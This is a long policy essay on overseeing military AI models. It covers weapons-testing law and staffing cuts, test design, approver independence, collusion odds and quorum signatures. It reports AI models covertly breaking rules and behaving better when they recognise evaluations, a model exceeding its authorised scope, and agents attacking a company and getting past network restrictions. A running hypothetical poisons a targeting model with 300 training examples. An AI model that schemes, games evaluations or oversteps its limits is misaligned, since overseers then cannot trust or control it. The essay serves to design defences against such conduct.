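1. The Director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding. Operational testing cannot start before this.
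2. The armed forces run the tests. The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
3. The Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The defence secretary, two under secretaries and the defence committees of Congress receive the report. The committees must get exactly the same text as the secretary, who may attach comments.
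5. The department may then decide to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch that comes before full manufacture.

The department has to wait for the Director's report, but it can proceed even if the report is unfavourable. If the Director finds a missile unsuitable for combat, the secretary can still order thousands of them once the committees have received that finding. The Director's only real veto is over the test plan.

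The department can also send a weapon into operational use before the Director has reported on its tests, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. Troops could therefore be fighting with missiles from the first batch while the Director's staff were still analysing the tests.

An unfavourable report still makes full production harder to defend, because the committees that receive it also control the money.

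### A gate designed for factories

An AI model doesn't go through low-rate production. Once a company has trained it, an administrator can copy the weights to ten thousand machines in an afternoon, so there is no production decision for the Director's report to precede.

The law also covers only major programmes, meaning those above certain cost thresholds and any others that the Director or the secretary designates, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that monitors government. A new version of a commercial chatbot would not normally qualify. The department also buys much of its software through a separate pathway, and a 2019 law generally keeps programmes on that pathway from counting as major.

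If a model is part of a missile or aircraft that qualifies, the armed forces test it with the rest of the system. But the law requires only one report, before full production, so retraining the model a year later would not trigger a second.

Department policy partly fills the gap. In an earlier review, GAO found that the policies for the software pathway already contained some good practices for testing, while those for major programmes and fast-track weapon projects largely lacked them. GAO's good practices include involving testers early and testing repeatedly. Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

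The Director could designate a targeting platform such as Maven as a major programme, but someone would then have to decide what counts as its full production. A new law requiring a report before a model version goes into service would be simpler.

Such a law would need its own definition of a realistic test. The current definition excludes assessments based only on computer simulation. That makes sense for a model that steers a drone, which has to cope with wind and dust. But a model that ranks vehicles from written reports does nearly the same work in a test room as in a headquarters, if the reports are real.

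### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

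The table shows the office's authorised civilian posts, as reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It combines the four groups that oversee air, naval, land, and space and strategic weapons.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Four warfare areas | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
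| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different staffing figures from before the cut. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing the same GAO report, gives 126 authorised civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians working in the office. By January 2026 the office had recovered to about half of the 89 posts in the table, or about a third of the 126.

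The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, but the workload of its remaining staff rose from about four programmes per warfare-area post to about six in January 2026. GAO found that the officers who follow individual programmes had been assigned more of them, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped work on a research institute's contract to manage the data.

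The cuts did not cause every removal from the list. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* (2026), some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. The article also reported that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the middle tier, a fast-track route for new weapons. The office's staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid legally required tests.

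Hegseth argues more broadly that slow purchasing also endangers soldiers, because weapons can arrive too late to protect them. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Former senior officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but would remove independent oversight. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

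GAO also concluded that the cuts had made it more likely that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because fewer testers will document fewer faults.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August 2026 to reverse the cuts, saying the department had still not supplied any analysis to justify them. They also objected that the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. An official said the office did so because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

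Congress has responded mildly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the Director to meet the office's legal duties, but it sets no minimum staffing level. The House's 2027 bill, listed on Bill Sponsor, has a section on the office's deputy directors, whose posts were lost in the cuts. The 2027 act was still in final negotiations in early December 2026, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

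Democrats won both houses in November. Jack Reed, who called the cuts "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Thirty days to adopt a model

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. In his AI strategy memo of that date, he also called for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release.

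Independent testing could fit into 30 days if there were enough testers. Suppose the department adopted 48 new model versions a year, and testing each took three people three weeks. That would be 432 weeks of work, enough to occupy nine to ten full-time testers. The test office would have to assign about a fifth of its 45 civilian posts to testing models, and few of its current staff are likely to have the skills.

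### The review for autonomous weapons

The department has a separate review for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Directive 3000.09 requires tests of software and hardware in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the forces use it. The directive suits model updates better than the production law does, because the forces have to test a weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates.

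The directive also has gaps. It applies to weapon systems, so a model that only ranks targets for an officer probably falls outside it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a representative in the working group that advises the reviewers, but the director does not make the decision. And because the directive is department policy, a secretary can rewrite it.

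Congress requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 act also requires notice of waivers. Legislators will therefore learn when the deputy secretary waives a review, but the notice gives them no power to stop the weapon.

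Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set requirements for how the department reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and AI. Congress could also write the directive into law, so that a secretary could no longer relax it alone.

### What a test can miss

Testers can find effects that a careful data reviewer would miss, as when wrong advice about cars taught GPT-4o to suggest robbing a bank.

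On the other hand, testers can try only a few situations, so a field test could easily include no vehicle with the painted marking. A model can rank every vehicle sensibly except those with one marking. Testers can learn more from a few trials of a rifle, because one that jams in fine sand will probably also jam in coarse dust.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published figures on this in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information they should have reported. After special training, the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

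These results are less impressive than they look because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Later models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, have also learned to recognise evaluations.

A force could make its tests harder to recognise by running a new model beside the old one for a few weeks. Both would receive the same live reports, but officers would see only the old model's rankings, and testers would compare the two sets. This would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger the enemy had not yet used. It also could not show whether the model would refuse an unlawful order, unless somebody gave one during the trial. Testers would have to invent such orders, and the model might recognise them as tests.

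### When a company stops its own release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The case supports testing how a model behaves, since a reviewer would be unlikely to find a tendency to exceed instructions by reading the training data. That tendency would also be dangerous in a military model. For example, an agent that an officer told to map an enemy network might attack it.

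This case is weaker evidence that internal testers can be relied on to stop a release. OpenAI's managers had unusually strong reasons to listen to the testers. In July the company's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and on 20 September another agent had got past network restrictions during training. The managers could also have overruled the testers, and outsiders might never have heard about the results.

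A defence contractor's testers might have less influence, particularly if the contractor faced a penalty for late delivery.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Evaluators inside a company could test unreleased models and might hear about incidents in time to act. But they would rely on the company for access and might hesitate to offend it.

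On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

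An auditor's bad report could embarrass a company that had signed the accord, but the accord could not force the company to hold back a release. The accord also would not apply to the contractor in the example, which adapts someone else's model and is not one of the six signatories.

### A veto with an appeal

Independent testers should be able to block the release of any update that affects a military model's obedience, refusals or target classes, but senior officials need a way to overrule them. Tests produce false alarms as well as misses. In the auditing game, for example, the auditors accused all three honest models. Suppose 2 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers catch 60 per cent of the faulty ones but wrongly fail 10 per cent of the sound ones. They would block about 11 updates, of which about 10 would be sound. Some of those might contain urgent repairs, such as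 training the model to recognise launchers the enemy has repainted.

Blocking a release is also much milder than the "operational veto" that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting, because the force keeps the version it is already using. A corrupt tester could withhold an improvement but could not change what the model does. Losing the improvement might still get people killed, which is another reason to allow an appeal.

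The appeal should go to a senior official who does not run the programme and will not gain from meeting its deadline. That official would accept the risk in writing, for a named unit and a limited period, while testers continued their work. Congress should receive the testers' unaltered report and the official's reasons, much as it now receives the Director's report with the secretary's comments.

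Testers also need protection from staff cuts. A defense secretary who could not abolish their veto could still cut their office's staff, as Hegseth did in 2025. If updates could go ahead whenever the testers missed a deadline, such cuts would remove the veto in practice. Requiring updates to wait is better, because a shortage of testers would then delay every new model and give the department a reason to hire more. However, this rule would also tempt officials to grant more exceptions.

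## Who should the two approvers be, and what stops them colluding?

Suppose a colonel runs a targeting programme and wants the model trained on the 300 examples about the painted marking by Friday. He can order one captain to submit the examples and another to approve them. Both signatures would then reflect only the colonel's decision.

Military law makes it dangerous for the second captain to refuse. According to Brookings (2020), service members who disobey a lawful command from a superior officer face court-martial, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Under the military's manual for courts-martial, an order may be inferred to be lawful unless it is patently illegal. An order to approve a batch of training data would rarely look patently illegal, even if the data later led a force to attack ambulances.

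### The lowest person who can direct both

One way to judge the independence of two approvers is to find the lowest-ranking person who can give orders to both. The table applies this test to five pairings, and its last column is a judgement about how each would probably fail.

| Pairing | Lowest person who can direct both | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers in one unit | The unit's commander | One order produces both signatures |
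| An officer and a civilian official on one programme | The head of the programme | Both have the same deadline |
| Officers from two services | Usually the defence secretary, or a joint commander if both serve under one | Each service may approve the other's changes in return for the same favour |
| Officials from two departments | The president | Few outsiders know the work or have access to it |
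| A government official and a company employee | Nobody | The company wants the next contract |

Pairing a civilian with a uniformed officer has some value even if both work on the same programme. A civilian who refuses to sign may lose a job but does not normally face a court-martial, and can resign more easily than an officer. The two also tend to know different things, since the officer may have used such a model in the field and the civilian may have worked on its data for years. But if the same colonel writes both their appraisals, he can still put pressure on both.

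Approvers from two departments are the hardest to pressure, but also the scarcest. A contractor with 20 controlled changes a week could not send them all to another department. It could require approvers from two departments only for changes to obedience and refusal, and approvers from two military services for changes to target classes.

### When civilians held the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of US atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, an agency outside the armed forces whose five civilian members the president appointed. The early bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could have used it. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority, President Truman told his defence secretary in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

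The generals objected that they needed the weapons at hand in an emergency and that crews could not rely on a bomb they had never handled or repaired. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) also records the reply of Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory. He thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain and that the specialists who inspected them would find ways to improve them. Truman sided with the civilians that July.

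The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept control of American nuclear weapons for only a few years. When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, there were about 1,000 bombs, and the commission held all but a few dozen, according to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012). By 1961 there were about 18,000 weapons, and the commission held less than a tenth of them. A short official history, which White House aide Sam Belk forwarded in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, describes the change. Truman authorised the first transfers during the Korean War. Eisenhower then moved many more weapons to bases and ships, where they would be ready for use. In 1955 he told the commission to keep custody of the most powerful of these dispersed weapons, but an agreement the next year let it name military officers as its "custodians", so members of the armed forces guarded weapons that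 were officially in the commission's custody.

A force could weaken joint approval of model changes in the same way. The rules might require a signature from an outside agency, but the agency, short of staff, might let an officer on the programme sign on its behalf.

The United States also gave up separate custodians for one group of nuclear weapons to save money. In the 1960s, state National Guard units operated some of the Nike Hercules air defence missiles in the United States. These units were not then part of the Department of Defense, so about six active-duty soldiers at each site controlled access to the nuclear warheads. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officers, wanted to give that job to the Guard's own technicians, whom a new law had made federal employees. The deputy defence secretary asked for arguments that safety and control would not suffer. The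 department expected the change to free about 280 soldiers and save $2.3 million a year, and President Nixon approved it in early 1970.

That decision may have been reasonable, because the government required the technicians to meet the same standards and the history records no resulting misuse. But a separate custodian costs money every year, and its benefit is hard to see because it consists of misuse that doesn't happen.

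The Department of Energy, a successor to the commission, still designs, builds, transports and dismantles the warheads through its nuclear security agency. The Department of Defense has custody of them for most of their lives. A 1983 memorandum commits both departments to "dual-agency judgment" on safety, security and control. A second department could similarly approve the tests and the list of permitted changes for military models, and leave daily operation to the armed forces.

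Both agencies answered to the president throughout this history. Civilian custody gave Truman a check on his generals, but it was not designed to restrain him.

### A second key for the party

China's army pairs its commanders with political commissars. In larger units the two hold equal rank. The commander directs operations and training, while the commissar looks after personnel, discipline and loyalty to the Communist Party. Major decisions normally go to the unit's party committee, where both are leading members.

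Pairing a commander with a political commissar is a real two-person check, since a commander who planned a mutiny would have to deceive or recruit the commissar. But both officers owe their posts to the party, and a leader who controls the party can direct them both. In July 2023 China simultaneously replaced the commander and the commissar of its Rocket Force, which operates its nuclear missiles. It gave no public explanation at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether the pair had failed together or had lost the leadership's trust.

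A democracy could create something similar by accident. Suppose a president, worried that career officials were blocking his policies, gave a political appointee the second signature on every model change. The appointee might stop a dishonest engineer, but would probably also approve any change that made the model more obedient to the president. To prevent this, the law could require approvers to judge each change against a published rule, such as one that models must refuse unlawful orders, and bar them from considering whether the change suits the administration.

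### The person the rule does not bind

The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two-person concept applies only to the people who handle the weapons and carry out the order.

The launch procedure also limits what those people can prevent. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. Both members of a crew must turn their keys to cast its vote, but two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. The crews would know too little to judge the order. Knight-Boyle explains that only the senior officers who first received it could ask why the president wanted a strike. Those officers must refuse an illegal order, though the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts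 about legality would more often lead to consultation and a revised order.

Officials have occasionally tried to add an informal check. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, feared that President Nixon was unstable and told officers to consult him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before acting on a launch order. General Mark Milley gave similar advice in the last weeks of President Trump's first term. According to Knight-Boyle, neither instruction would have bound the officers.

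Several proposals would make the check formal. Two security scholars, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, suggested that the defence secretary should certify that an order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Knight-Boyle sees several problems with a second approver:

- The constitution probably doesn't allow an unelected official to veto the commander-in-chief.
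- A president appoints these officials, so they are poor checks on that president.
- An enemy could kill the second approver, or the two could disagree while missiles were in the air.

The objection about time hardly applies to AI training. A president facing incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide, but a change to a model's obedience takes days or weeks to prepare, train and test. The people doing that work also know much more than a missile crew. An analyst who reads examples that teach a model to obey one person can see their purpose.

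The other two objections still apply. A head of government who wanted a model to stop refusing certain orders could tell the defence secretary to have it changed, and the secretary could replace any approver who objected. The approvers would have a stronger legal case for refusing if a statute already prohibited the change. The constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, so it could forbid training a military model to put any individual's orders above the law. An order to do so would then be plainly unlawful, and the approvers would have a duty to refuse it. A president might still claim that the statute interfered with his command of the forces, and NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear threats, calls the constitution's division of war powers "notoriously murky".

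Davidson and colleagues expect that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They think some safeguards would survive because no leader could remove them alone, and others would at least be hard to abolish once they were working well. They also propose that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, which would limit the damage if every approver gave in.

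### Every auditor in one branch

Auditors could check a trained model for loyalty to a leader, but Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argued in 2026 that every institution in a position to evaluate the models used in the US government belongs to the executive branch, which answers to the president. Those institutions have good reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for one that favours the executive.

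The executive can also hurt the companies, because it awards contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025 its contracts included Pentagon agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. Dillingham and colleagues therefore think that a company might bias a model without being told to, because it expects officials to approve the model faster. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the access an evaluator needs to check a model also gives the evaluator a way to shape it.

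One proposal is for Congress to set up its own technical team, possibly in the Government Accountability Office or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models the government uses. It would check them for loyalty to any official over the law and report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until the team exists, independent researchers could test the commercial versions, which many officials also use.

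The conflict of interest seems real, though there is no public evidence that any administration has planted a loyalty in a model. Knight-Boyle notes that the current administration has dismissed inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments, which suggests that an auditor within the executive branch would also be vulnerable to dismissal.

The remedy is less certain to work. Dillingham and colleagues suggest that a company under pressure could credibly say that testers would detect any hidden objective. But in the auditing games, teams with access to the weights missed hidden behaviour, so an official might reasonably doubt this. Tests of a commercial model would also reveal little about a military version with different weights. And a congressional team would lose much of its independence whenever the president's party controlled both houses. The team would need guaranteed access to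 classified models, and the minority party would need the right to see its reports.

### What Congress can and cannot approve

The constitution almost certainly bars a congressional committee from holding the second signature on sensitive changes, though this would be the simplest way to place an approver outside the executive. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House of Representatives had used a power granted by statute to overturn, by its own resolution, the immigration service's suspension of a man's deportation. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can alter people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A committee that blocked a model update would also be acting without either step.

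The Government Accountability Office could not be the second approver. Congress can remove the head of the office, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office's staff could test a model and report that it obeyed unlawful orders, but they could not stop the model's release.

Congress can still pass a law in advance, refuse to fund a system, or require the department to report a change and then wait. The *Chadha* opinion accepted report-and-wait rules. For example, a statute could require 30 days' notice before the department changes whom a model obeys, with an exception for emergency repairs that the department would have to explain afterwards. Legislators could use the 30 days to hold a hearing or pass a bill, though the president could veto it. The notice would be more useful if it included the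 approvers' objections.

The second approver has to be someone in the executive branch or a company under contract. Outsiders can make that approval harder to misuse if they can see what both approvers did.

### Two corrupt approvers among forty

Even well-placed approvers may conspire. Suppose a department keeps a list of 40 qualified approvers, two of whom are corrupt. Each change needs signatures from two approvers, and its author is not on the list. If software picks the approvers at random, there are 780 possible pairs, so a harmful change has a 1 in 780 chance of being assigned to both corrupt approvers.

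If the author chooses the two approvers from the list of 40, a dishonest author can always choose the corrupt pair, and the 38 honest people make no difference. Spies also prefer to pick their own partners, as John Walker did. Letting any two of the 40 approve a change has the same flaw as the missile squadron's voting system, because refusing does not stop the people who agree.

The rule should also require two approvers in addition to the author. If the author counted as the first person and software drew only one approver, a dishonest author would be paired with a corrupt approver in 1 draw out of 20, which is 39 times as often as two drawn approvers would both be corrupt.

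The next table compares ways of choosing approvers, for a contractor with 20 controlled changes a week, or 1,040 a year.

| How the pair is chosen | Chance that the corrupt two work together during the year | Changes they review together, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The author chooses | Certain, if the author wants it | As many as the author likes |
| Software forms 20 fixed pairs for the year | 2.6 per cent | 1.3 |
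| Software draws a new pair for each change | 74 per cent | 1.3 |

Drawing a new pair of approvers for each change limits how much two corrupt approvers can do together, although it makes them much more likely to be paired at some point. If a fixed pair happened to be corrupt, they would know all year that they were paired and could pass about 52 changes together. With new draws, they would be paired only once or twice, without warning, and probably to review an honest engineer's work. The software must lock each change before it draws the names. Otherwise, a dishonest author could wait for the corrupt pair to be drawn and then add the 300 examples.

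Random pairing also makes it risky to propose a conspiracy. If two of the 40 approvers were corrupt, one who sounded out a randomly chosen partner would be talking to an honest person 38 times out of 39. Somebody would have to recruit 29 of the 40 to have a better-than-even chance of a corrupt pair.

These figures are for corrupt approvers scattered at random, but a commander could influence many people at once. Suppose 20 of the 40 are officers and a general orders them all to approve a change. A randomly drawn pair would both be officers 24 per cent of the time. If software always drew one officer and one civilian, that would never happen. Mixed pairs are therefore a good defence against orders, but the average chance of drawing two scattered conspirators remains 1 in 780.

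Random selection needs a reasonably large list. If a secret programme has only two independent reviewers, the same two people will be picked every time. Even on a list of 40, perhaps only five would know enough to recognise the marking. Software could pick one approver from those five and the other from the rest of the list, but a dishonest engineer would find it easier to win over five people than 40.

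### Rotation and repeated attempts

Approvers who work on the same programme for years get to know its engineers, may exchange favours with them, and learn who can keep a secret. Moving approvers to another programme every year or two interrupts this and brings in newcomers who will sometimes ask about old decisions. However, the programme loses knowledge with each move, since an approver needs months to learn its data. Moving only a quarter of the approvers at once would keep some experience in place.

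A dishonest engineer might also keep submitting the same change. It would take about 541 attempts to have an even chance of being assigned the corrupt pair, so the engineer would do better to rely on honest mistakes. Suppose an honest approver misses a well-disguised batch 30 per cent of the time and the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated. Both would then miss it 9 per cent of the time. If each attempt went to a new pair who knew nothing of earlier refusals, the engineer would have a 38 per cent chance of success within five attempts and 61 per cent within ten.

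Returning a rejected change to the same two approvers would remove most of that advantage. If one approver has left, the replacement should see the earlier objections. After two rejections, the change could go to a senior panel, which would either decide on the change or investigate its author. Software would need to compare new batches with rejected ones, because an engineer could split the 300 examples evenly among three other batches.

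### Making collusion expensive

Economists have studied collusion between supervisors and workers since at least 1986, when Jean Tirole published a model in which a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide what the supervisor has seen from their employer. In the simplest version, the employer can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for reporting the truth as the worker would pay for silence.

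An approver who joins a conspiracy gives up the reward for reporting it and risks punishment. Suppose a department pays $50,000 for reporting an attempt to corrupt a model, and a conspirator has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and considers prison and a lost career as bad as losing $1 million. A bribe would then have to exceed $150,000, or $300,000 for two approvers. This would stop most dishonest engineers, but a foreign intelligence service could easily pay it, and the Soviet Union paid Walker more than that.

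Conspirators also have to trust each other. If the department pays the reward and grants leniency only to the first person to confess, each conspirator has reason to worry that the other will confess first. Competition authorities make a similar offer to companies that fix prices.

The department should not reward every refusal, because approvers would soon reject good changes for the money. An engineer and an approver could also stage a discovery and split the reward. The department should pay a reward only after independent investigators have confirmed a deliberate attempt, and approvers' salaries should not depend on how many changes they reject.

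Tirole's model assumes that the employer wants the truth. A defence secretary or president who wants the harmful change may control the approver's promotions and rewards, and a president can pardon federal crimes. The approver would then gain by signing and lose by refusing, so no reward that the leader controls will deter them from signing.

### Refusing without punishment

Approvers need protection from their own superiors. For a uniformed approver, the most useful protection would be a standing rule that nobody may order an approval. An officer could still order the approver to finish a review by Friday, but any order to approve would be unlawful. Congress would have to put the rule into law, because a defence secretary could repeal a regulation.

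Superiors can punish people without a court-martial, for instance by giving them a poor appraisal or a distant posting. Somebody outside the programme should therefore write the approvers' appraisals and decide their next jobs. Approvers should serve fixed terms, and anyone who removes one early should have to send Congress the reasons, as a president must after dismissing the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Courts and lawyers disagree about how far Congress may protect an executive official from dismissal, but a duty to give reasons would restrict the executive less than a ban on dismissal.

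An approver who suspects that a senior official is behind a change also needs somewhere outside the department to report it, because an internal complaint could reach the person it accuses. Forethought wants national security whistleblowers to have clearer rights to speak to Congress. For a secret programme, the law would have to name legislators and staff with the right clearances, because otherwise the approver could commit a crime by describing the 300 examples.

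## How can software refuse to act without several approvals?

Choosing honest approvers achieves little if an engineer can start a training run without asking them. Many offices record approval on a form or in an email, but the person who needs the approval already has the password to act without it. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process and edited Grok's system prompt.

With quorum approval, a computer carries out a command only after it has received valid approvals from a set number of named people, regardless of excuses or deadlines. The cryptography behind this is decades old, but the systems around it are harder to get right.

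### Signatures, keys and shares

Each approver has two linked numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they share. Software combines the private key with a file's fingerprint to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact file. If an engineer then changes one word of a training example in the file, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches.

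Anyone who stole a copy of an approver's private key could sign as that approver, so approvers keep their keys in hardware such as a smart card or a USB token. Servers use a larger device called a hardware security module, which signs internally and resists attempts to extract the key.

In the simplest quorum, a computer stores five approvers' public keys and waits for three valid signatures before acting. The signatures show who approved, but every machine that enforces the rule needs an up-to-date list of keys. A drone out of contact for weeks may not have one.

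Secret sharing avoids the list by dividing a single key among several people. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. If the key is the number 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it, a trusted person picks a curve whose height is 7 at position zero, such as x² + 2x + 7. That person then gives the five people the curve's heights at positions 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of those points, so any three people can work out its height at zero. The first three calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

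Two people who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. If they hold 10 and 15, a third share of 22 would make the key 7, 23 would make it 8, and 24 would make it 9. Real keys are very large, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so the size of a share gives no hint either.

With plain secret sharing, three people have to put the key back together on some computer, whose administrator could copy it and sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this risk by never assembling the key. Each person uses their share to make a partial signature, and software combines three partial signatures into one ordinary signature. A drone then needs only one public key to check it. The combined signature usually doesn't reveal which three people took part, so the pipeline has to record that separately.

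The table compares four quorums. The last column assumes that each keyholder is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Corrupt keyholders needed to approve | Refusals needed to block | Keys the group can lose | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 per cent |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 per cent |
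| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 41 per cent |

A 3-of-5 rule is harder to corrupt than either smaller quorum, and enough keyholders are available more often, but no single keyholder can block an action.

### Following the 300 examples

The defence contractor can now rebuild its pipeline around these tools. The engineer still wants to add 300 examples about a painted marking to a fine-tuning set of 20,000.

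The engineer can propose a batch but can no longer write to the set. Software locks the 300 examples, takes their fingerprint and draws two approvers other than the engineer. Each approver signs a statement that names the batch, the dataset it will join and its purpose. Without the stated purpose, the engineer could take an analyst's signature approving the same 300 examples for a stress test and present it as approval for training. After verifying both signatures, the software merges the batch and takes a new fingerprint of all 20,300 examples. The engineer can no longer add examples without review or swap them after the approvers have read them.

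To train on the new set, the engineer submits a job file listing the fingerprints of the dataset, the training code and the base model, along with the settings. The file prevents the engineer from getting approval for one dataset and training on another.

The job file goes to the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the training computers. It checks for signatures from three roles: a data reviewer, a code reviewer and the government official responsible for the model. A second data reviewer's signature cannot replace the official's. The training computers then recalculate the fingerprint of the data they actually load, and stop if it differs from the one in the job file. The engineer cannot start a run alone as long as the computers accept work only from the scheduler. If the engineer can log in to them directly, he or she can bypass the signature check.

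When the run ends, a hardware security module signs a statement linking the fingerprint of the new weights to the job file. The engineer might copy the base model to a private machine and fine-tune it on the 300 examples, but the resulting weights would have no signed statement. Renaming the file or copying it over the approved one would not help. The tester's signed report also includes the weights' fingerprint, so nobody can test a clean model and release a different one.

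Releasing a model requires a 3-of-5 threshold signature, which can be produced only with three of the five key shares. The contractor could hold two shares, the Department of Defense two, and the separate firm that writes the hidden tests one. No organisation could then release a model by itself, even if an executive or a general controlled both of its keyholders. The signature covers the weights and the system prompt together, and machines in the field load only a package with a valid signature. This prevents an engineer from installing a private model and an administrator from adding a trigger phrase to the prompt.

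A 3-of-5 rule would let the contractor and the department release a model over the testing firm's objections. To give the testers a veto, a force would have to make the machines require their signature as well. Banerjee and Aarne also want independent confirmation that the deployed model matches the authorised one, followed by periodic checks while the model is in service.

### What the signatures prove

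If both approvers sign the batch of 300 examples, the rest of the pipeline works perfectly and produces a model that ranks the marked launchers last. The signatures prove that the holders of certain keys approved certain files in a certain order. They don't prove that the approvers read the files, that they acted freely, or that the change is safe.

Under the earlier assumptions, two honest approvers would both sign 9 well-disguised batches in 100. Four approvers would cut that to fewer than one in 100 if their mistakes were unrelated. But if none of the four knew whose marking it was, the extra signatures would add very little.

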